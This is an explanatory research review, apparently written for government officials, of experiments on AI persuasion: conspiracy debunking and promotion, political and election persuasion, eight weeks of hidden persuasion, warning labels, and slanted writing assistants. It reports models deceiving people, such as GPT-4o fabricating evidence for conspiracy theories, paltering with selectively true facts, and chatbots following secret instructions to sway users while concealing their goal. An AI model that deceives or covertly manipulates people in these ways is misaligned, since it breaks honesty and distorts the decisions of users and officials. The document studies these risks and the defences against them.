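When models were free to lie, arguing for the truth did not consistently move average belief more than arguing for falsehoods. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant started out 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the falsehoods. This case is extreme, but it shows how easily some people change the opinions that these experiments measure.

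Models that made more false claims were not obviously more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

An instruction to use only accurate arguments made GPT-4o about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, a practice known as paltering. An analyst who checked each claim would find most of them accurate but could still reach a false conclusion.

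A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist this kind of misuse, but the other three companies' models did not resist it.

Arguing against a theory did better than arguing for one on some other measures. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for a theory moved only 7% that far. Corrections also worked. After a debriefing, people who had heard the case for a theory believed it 5.8 points less than at the start. But this debriefing came within minutes. It began with a written warning that the AI might have lied, and then a second model that had read the whole conversation rebutted the false claims. An official who has taken bad advice from a biased model is unlikely to get a similar debriefing.

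The largest advantage for truth appeared when people wrote mock social media posts. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, the share rose by less than nine points with any model, and each increase could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. Officials who sign their briefings might be careful for the same reason, though a private belief can still influence which reports they read and which questions they ask.

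Some people were much easier to persuade than others. The researchers added how far the model could raise a person's belief to how far it could lower it. They estimated a total of 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to move in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Education made people only slightly more resistant, and political views made no reliable difference.

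### Resistant believers and obliging participants

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that this research relies too heavily on short-term changes in self-reported attitudes. They also read the transcripts of the 2024 conversations and found that the people most invested in a theory often argued back. Some treated the model as gullible: one complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows", and another was less willing than the model to trust official government sources as proof of transparency.

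The 2024 results support part of this criticism. Among participants who rated their theory as most important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). None of these experiments recruited through conspiracy groups, whose members are probably even more committed. Participants were also paid to talk to the debunking chatbot, and Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to.

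Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Costello, Pelrine and their colleagues cite evidence that this is not a serious problem in online experiments. They add that arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief without making people much more willing to share it, whereas a wish to please the researchers should have raised both. This second argument is weak, because people would more readily move a slider to please a researcher than write an embarrassing post.

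The election experiments provide better evidence. People who only read a statement that their claim was incorrect could guess what the researchers wanted as easily as people who had a conversation, but they changed their minds less. Politeness also doesn't easily explain why the effect spread to theories the model never mentioned. Politeness could still account for some of the change, and the only evidence about behaviour is what people said they would do.

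### What a firm opinion protects

An official can't assume that holding a view firmly makes her hard to persuade. People who believed in stolen elections and secret plots changed their minds in under ten minutes, even though they had collected their own evidence. The effect was considerably smaller, but still present, when the belief was important to a person's worldview. Officials who have built a career on a particular reading of a rival state's intentions may be more like the participants with such beliefs than like the average participant.

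However, these experiments did not test the case that matters most in a ministry, where a biased model argues against an experienced analyst's firm and often correct opinion. The debunking experiments used true facts to weaken firm but mostly false beliefs, while the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories used falsehoods to strengthen beliefs in people who were undecided. To argue against a correct opinion, the model would have to invent facts or present them selectively. The analyst might resist better than a conspiracy believer because more of the evidence supports her. Costello, Pelrine and their colleagues name sowing doubt in sceptics as a task for future research.

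Even a partial change in belief could change a decision. Suppose the analyst is 80% sure that the ceasefire will collapse, and her ministry withdraws its staff when the estimated risk passes 70%. A fall as large as the one in the first debunking experiment would lower her estimate to about 63%. She would still expect the ceasefire to collapse, but the ministry would not withdraw its staff.

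## What makes models persuasive, and are their arguments true?

Who can build a dangerously persuasive adviser depends on what makes models persuasive. If persuasiveness came mainly from size, only the few companies that can afford the largest models could build one. If it came from cheap adjustments or a sentence of instructions, a hostile intelligence service could get much of the same effect from free software.

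Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In their experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated a statement before and after talking with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions.

### Size, post-training and instructions

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers trained open models of many sizes on the same 100,000 example conversations. Commercial chatbots also differ in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation, so comparing them wouldn't show the effect of size alone. Among the open models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect.

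Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The two versions apparently differed only in post-training, and OpenAI has not published what it changed. The 3.5-point difference is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

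The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. The other method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smaller of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

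The models' instructions made a similar difference. Each model received one of eight at random, and the simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can". An instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simplest instruction. Deep canvassing, which uses sympathetic listening and personal stories, also did worse than the simplest instruction.

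Personalization had little effect, adding no more than one point in any version the researchers tested. They gave models the participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained the models or the reward model on nine personal details such as age and party. Personal data seemed to help GPT-4 much more in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, but that experiment was far smaller and its estimates were imprecise.

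The table gives the main gains in points and as a percentage of the effect without the change. The two are easy to confuse. If a model's effect rises from 6 points to 9, the gain is 3 points, or 50%.

| Change | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, all models | 1.59 | 15% |
| GPT-4o's newer post-training | 3.50 | about 40% |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 32% |
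| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 27% |
| Personalization | 0.43 | 5% |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 52% |

Hackenburg and colleagues' headline gains in persuasiveness, up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting, are relative. The 51% is consistent with the improvement in the small Llama model.

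The advantage of conversation is less settled than the table suggests. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The larger British experiments could detect smaller differences, and in them both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were more persuasive in conversation.

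A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained, or 3 to 4 points of the initial 9 or so. Changes in policy opinions faded much more than changes in conspiracy beliefs, which barely faded in two months.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think that many of these changes worked by getting models to supply more information. They counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

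But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, such as better-chosen facts or a better tone.

### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker with access to web search rated the claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of all claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

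| Change | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o, told to use facts | 62%, against 78% under other instructions |
| GPT-4.5, told to use facts (second experiment) | 56%, against 70% |
| GPT-4.5, told to use facts (third experiment) | 72%, against 82% |
| GPT-4o's newer post-training | 12.5 points lower |
| Reward model, open models | 2.2 points lower |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, post-training and personalization. The effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it would be 26.1 points. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, so a listener would hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

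These results do not mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, the researchers also found no extra effect from inaccurate claims after controlling for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped run the experiments, suggests another explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*: a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material.

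That explanation fits the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which instructing GPT-4o to be truthful made it about two thirds less effective at promoting them. A model arguing for a false theory runs out of true supporting facts much sooner than one arguing for an ordinary policy.

Models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. With post-training held constant, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations raised models' accuracy by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. A developer could therefore make a persuasive model more truthful, but optimising only for persuasion will probably lead to more errors, even if the developer doesn't intend them.

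### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could change support for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, then had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of them, chosen at random. The model was told to be respectful and factual and to address a topic the participant cared about. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

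These experiments measured the gap between people who talked with a model supporting one candidate and people who talked with a model supporting the other. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, so these gaps are not directly comparable with effects measured against a control group.

| Election | Gap between the two groups (points) |
|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2.9 |
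| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 |

Even the small American effect is larger than that of a typical political advertisement, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In the American experiment, the models also had instructions to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but they had no significant effect on how likely those people said they were to vote.

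Most Americans already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, which probably explains why the effect was so small there. When Lin and colleagues asked Massachusetts voters about a ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs, the gap was 22.7 points among people without extreme views. Strong opponents, of whom there were only 99, moved 14.8 points towards legalisation compared with a control group. An official may likewise be much easier to persuade about a new crisis than about a rival state she has followed for years.

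Facts mattered here too. When the researchers told the models not to use specific facts, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. Removing personalization in Poland shrank it by 1.6 points, but the interval ranged from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase.

Models that supported the right-leaning candidate were less accurate in all three countries. On a 100-point scale, the difference was about 3 points in Canada, 6 in Poland and 22.5 in the United States. An AI fact-checker produced these ratings and may itself have been biased. Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its US verdicts to a balanced group of 801 Democrats and Republicans, and on average the group agreed with each one. In Canada, models that avoided specific facts were both less accurate and less persuasive, which is another exception to the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy.

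About a third of the change in Americans' candidate preference remained more than a month later, based on comparing each person's immediate and later changes of opinion. Directly comparing the two groups at follow-up gave a similar figure, 26% of the original gap, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. The models argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers measured how many more people sided with the model than in a group that received no persuasion, so an effect of 20 points means 20 more people in every hundred, not 20 points on an opinion scale.

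The models persuaded 20.3% of people on immigration, compared with 13.5% for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the models persuaded 13.6% and the video 5.9%. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault showed viewers a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers estimated the video's effect from an earlier experiment.

In that earlier work, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the same three researchers and others found no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than campaign videos. Newer models seem to be more persuasive than the videos. But neither study compares equal amounts of persuasive material, since the model wrote more than 600 words in a typical conversation in the newer one. Campaigns can also show a video to millions of people who would never agree to debate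 a chatbot.

Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which was to use facts. The table shows how many additional people in every hundred the models persuaded with a plain instruction to persuade and with the instruction to use facts.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
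| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but the gains were small and could be due to chance. The drop for the two GPT models was much larger. The best instruction for one model can evidently be a bad one for another, so a ministry can't assume that a safety test of one product applies to another.

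When Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate what the models did in 4,790 of the conversations, explicit sources and numbers were not associated with opinion change. Urging the listener to act, for example by signing a petition, was most strongly associated with opinion change, and rebutting the listener was associated with less change. These are correlations, so a model may have suggested petitions because the listener already agreed, or rebutted her because she didn't. The results are still evidence against a simple rule that more facts always persuade more. The newer models may also have used plenty of facts without being told to, in which case telling them to use facts would have had little effect.

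All of these experiments measured opinions. In later experiments with 14,779 UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues also found sizeable effects on real actions, such as signing petitions.

### Are persuaded people reasoning well?

This evidence can be read as encouraging. People changed their minds when a polite partner gave them reasons and facts, and persuading them did not require flattery or tricks tailored to their personality. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes a similar democratic ideal, in which voters and policymakers weigh the evidence for a range of views and follow the better argument. Vargiu and Nai draw the hopeful lesson that civility and facts still matter. On this view, an official who never changed her mind after hearing 20 relevant facts would be bad at her job.

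Argyle points out that the ideal requires people to have reliable information about many positions. The models in these experiments presented only one side, and some of their claims were false. If a conversation using the most persuasive combination of methods lasted the average nine minutes, the model would make a new claim every 24 seconds. People can't check claims that fast, so they have to judge them by how plausible they sound, or trust the model.

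Spot checks would help catch false claims. If 30% of 22 claims are inaccurate and an analyst checks three at random, she will find at least one false claim about two-thirds of the time, which should make her suspicious of the rest. But spot checks won't expose paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Rand says in a news report republished by The Good Men Project that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

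In the election experiments, chance determined which model people talked to, and so which evidence they heard. Similar people moved towards different candidates as a result, though each may have responded sensibly to what they heard. People who know they are talking to an advocate should allow for the arguments it leaves out. The participants knew they were talking to one, yet they still moved. An official who thinks her model is neutral has less reason to make that allowance.

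The encouraging reading is therefore most plausible when a model presents both sides accurately or the listener hears from opposing advocates, and least plausible when nobody argues against a biased adviser.

### A benchmark for good influence

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without first agreeing on which opinions are correct. It compares a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If people accept this as a fair way to change minds, there is at least a preliminary case that a model that shifts opinion in the same directions is a good influence.

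The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade. A control group talked to the models about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

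Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the issue seems to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some of them much more than others.

However, the AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was essentially unchanged after them, whereas it shrank by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the deliberative polls. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that a model's replies are more likely than a political opponent's to be what the user wants to hear, but they did not test this.

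Matching the polls is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A model could move people in the right direction for bad reasons, or match the polls on 64 proposals and mislead people on the one that matters to whoever tampered with it. Deliberative polls can also be biased, because somebody has to choose the briefing materials and the experts. They go out of date too, which is why the researchers left out immigration. If a model's results differ from a poll's, the model may have better information, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case and advise against training models to match the polls.

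The main obstacle for a foreign ministry is that no random sample of citizens has spent a weekend deliberating on whether a particular ceasefire will hold. But a ministry could adapt the method by having one panel of analysts study balanced evidence and question experts who disagree, having another group of analysts consult the model, and comparing how each group's opinions change.

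## Do the effects last in ordinary use, and do warnings weaken them?

Researchers usually measure persuasion by paying people to discuss a subject the researchers have chosen, with nobody else arguing the other side. In ordinary life, people can close the chat, ask about something else, or hear the opposite case from a colleague an hour later. Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it.

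*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that winning over one American voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional campaigning, including the high cost of getting people to receive the message. However, chatbots are much harder to use on a large scale.

Short experiments could also understate a model's influence, because participants use an unfamiliar model once, whereas regular users may have trusted their model for months and could see the same argument from it many times.

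### Eight weeks with a hidden aim

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and voice, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. About half of the participants in the main experiment were Democrats and a sixth were Republicans.

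Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.
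- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

Under the secret instruction, when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the model was supposed to mention UBI in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was supposed to leave the subject alone. The researchers chose UBI because many Americans have no settled view of it and because everyday questions about work and money can lead to it.

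Even so, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to the service for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the secretly targeted group had seen at least one mention. People the chatbot tried to turn in favor of UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people it tried to turn against UBI.

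### Which effects the experiment rules out

The table shows how far opinions moved in the intended direction, with 95% confidence intervals. A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions differ.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Opinion of UBI, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
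| Support for paying $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of hidden persuasion passed the researchers' one-sided significance test, which counts only movement in the intended direction. But the interval reaches zero, so there may have been no effect. The upper ends of the intervals are more informative. At 95% confidence, they rule out an average effect above 0.069 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. They also rule out a swing of more than 3.7 points in a hypothetical vote on the monthly payment. A two-point swing, which could decide a close election, is still possible.

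These averages include many people who never saw the argument. The secret instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an estimate of about 0.07 standard deviations for the people the argument reached, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.136. Even the top of that range is less than two fifths of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the subject can't fully explain the smaller effect.

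Velez and colleagues think a passing mention is a much weaker treatment than a full conversation. In conversations that raised UBI, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The models themselves were persuasive in a separate test with open conversations about UBI, where DeepSeek moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

Repetition didn't seem to increase persuasion either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for UBI later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. They averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, though, so we can infer little about people who hear the same argument every day.

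The effect of the mentions may also have worn off quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening to mention UBI in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only weak evidence. The effects of full conversations have lasted longer. Belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months after conversations debunking them, and at least a third of the effect of some political conversations remained after one month.

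Some features of the experiment, such as the choice of UBI and the added economic topics, probably made persuasion easier than usual. Others made it harder, since nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade and participants knew that the study might expose them to persuasive material.

### When the subject does come up

A smaller test on the same service is more relevant to officials. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account.

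The secret advocate moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister this test, but its results suggest that a hidden aim can work reasonably well once people are talking about the subject it concerns.

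In the main experiment, people with the secretly instructed chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they trusted it and used it as much as the control group did. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could get larger effects only by having the chatbot push harder, which would make the manipulation easier to detect and drive customers away.

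However, people can notice persuasion and still be swayed by it. Participants in the open conversation were far more likely than people who had a neutral chat to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations), but it still moved them ten times as far as the hidden persuasion did.

### What warnings achieve

An explicit warning might weaken AI persuasion more than a user's own suspicion does. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who each held a common economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT then argued for the consensus view of academic economists, under instructions not to make anything up.

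Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. This warning cut persuasion by 23%. The strongest version also described political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party. It cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). A neutral notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts made no detectable difference.

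People who saw the strongest message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. The warnings worked about equally well whether people said they knew a lot or a little about the topic.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning of a few sentences in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that models may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model about housing or another political question. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Also telling participants which side the model would argue for had no detectable further effect.

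The figure of one half is approximate and evidently depends on how one combines the topics. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, while the average change without a warning was 8.4. Dividing 2.1 by 8.4 would be misleading, because the two averages weight the topics differently.

This general warning may have worked where the neutral notice failed because it described a possible motive, while the notice described a flaw that developers were trying to fix. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but a third experiment, run in Britain, is consistent with this explanation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults talked to a persuasive chatbot. Their opinions shifted by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated"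 label. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, the shift was 6.3 points, about half as large.

The label probably had no effect because people already knew what it said. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, which is the kind of disclosure that made no difference in this study.

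The strongest protection came from warnings during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model with a hidden, harmful aim. For some of them, an interface flagged manipulative tactics, such as flattery and false urgency, and explained the hidden incentive behind them. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards the model's aim. But the researchers had built the manipulative model and knew its aim. Flattery is also easier to flag than a misleading choice of true facts.

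Warnings failed with biased autocomplete suggestions, and even where they work, they don't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people less responsive to a model that was giving them accurate information. Suppose the analyst who expects a ceasefire to collapse with 40% probability would normally move 9 points towards a model's answer of 70%. A warning that halves the influence of all advice would reduce that shift to 4.5 points, which helps if the model is wrong but loses half of a useful correction if it is right. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether people still accepted good advice.

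### Officials bring their own questions

Officials can discuss policy with a model without being paid or assigned to do so in a study. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, described in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area. The chatbot's answer determines which arguments she sees and which look like the consensus.

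The hidden persuader's main obstacle in the field experiment was that users rarely raised a relevant subject, and when they did, it added only a sentence or two. An analyst responsible for a ceasefire may ask about it every day and read several paragraphs each time, so the field experiment's small effect offers her ministry little reassurance. The social media test is closer to her situation because participants discussed the subject of the chatbot's hidden aim, though they had no professional responsibility for that subject.

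People seem to take a model's advice even on problems they care about. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) describes a British trial in which participants discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% later reported that they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* gives a figure of 60% for high-stakes recommendations on severe personal problems. These figures are self-reported, and some people would have done the same thing without the advice. The advice was rarely unsafe, so the trial doesn't show that people would follow harmful recommendations as readily.

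Officials have some protection that people in a laboratory lack. Colleagues disagree with them, other departments send their own assessments, and events can prove a forecast wrong. If a model predicts every month that a ceasefire will collapse and the ceasefire holds, an analyst has a reason to doubt the model. This protection weakens if her colleagues consult the same model, because they may repeat its arguments to her as their own.

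A ministry could also warn its staff without knowing which way a model was biased, since the general warning worked about as well as the specific one. But all of these experiments tested warnings in a single conversation, and an official might see the same notice every morning for a year. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that a warning's effect may fade as people get used to seeing it.

Velez and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. This should catch a broad political slant, but it would miss a model altered to mislead people about one ceasefire unless the auditors happened to ask about that ceasefire.

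## Can a biased writing assistant change its user's opinion?

A writing assistant works inside an analyst's own text, whereas a chatbot's replies appear separately from what she writes. When she pauses, the assistant suggests the next few words in grey, as autocomplete does in Gmail and Outlook. She can accept the words, edit them, or ignore them and keep typing. Whatever she keeps goes out under her name. If the suggestions lean one way, she has no opponent whose case she might resist, as she would when arguing with a chatbot.

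People tend to stay with whichever option takes the least effort, so a writing assistant that makes one opinion easier to express than another may change what they write and then, perhaps, what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call this influence "latent persuasion" in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Somebody could build in the bias deliberately, or it could come unintentionally from the training text.

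### The social media experiment

To test this, the researchers had 1,506 Americans write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to write alone, about a third to write with an assistant slanted in favour of social media, and about a third to write with one slanted against it. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and appeared about a second and a half after the participant stopped typing. Participants pressed the tab key to accept them a word at a time.

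The researchers slanted the assistant with hidden instructions. They placed one before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). But when participants argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions followed their view, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended view. Anyone who controls an assistant's instructions could do the same without training a model.

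A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, and the critical assistant raised the share of critical sentences from 38% to about 55%.

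Participants then took a survey about their own views. Of those who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The two assistants moved stated opinions in the direction of their bias by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. They had a larger effect on the essays, about 0.5 standard deviations.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just declared a view may feel bound to defend it. Afterwards, they asked participants to recall their earlier opinions, but the assistants had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so it's hard to say how much any one person's opinion changed. The comparison between groups doesn't depend on memory, though, and simply having an assistant can't explain the result, because the two assistants moved people in opposite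 directions.

### Were people just saving effort?

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the model. The rest were mixtures, typically a few words from the participant and an ending from the model. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions. But one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of their post, so some paid participants probably accepted any suggestion to finish quickly.

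The researchers also compared fast and slow writers, scoring their essays from −1 (all sentences critical) to 1 (all favourable). The assistants shifted the essays by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Haste therefore seems to explain some of the effect but not all of it. But people chose their own pace, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the subject.

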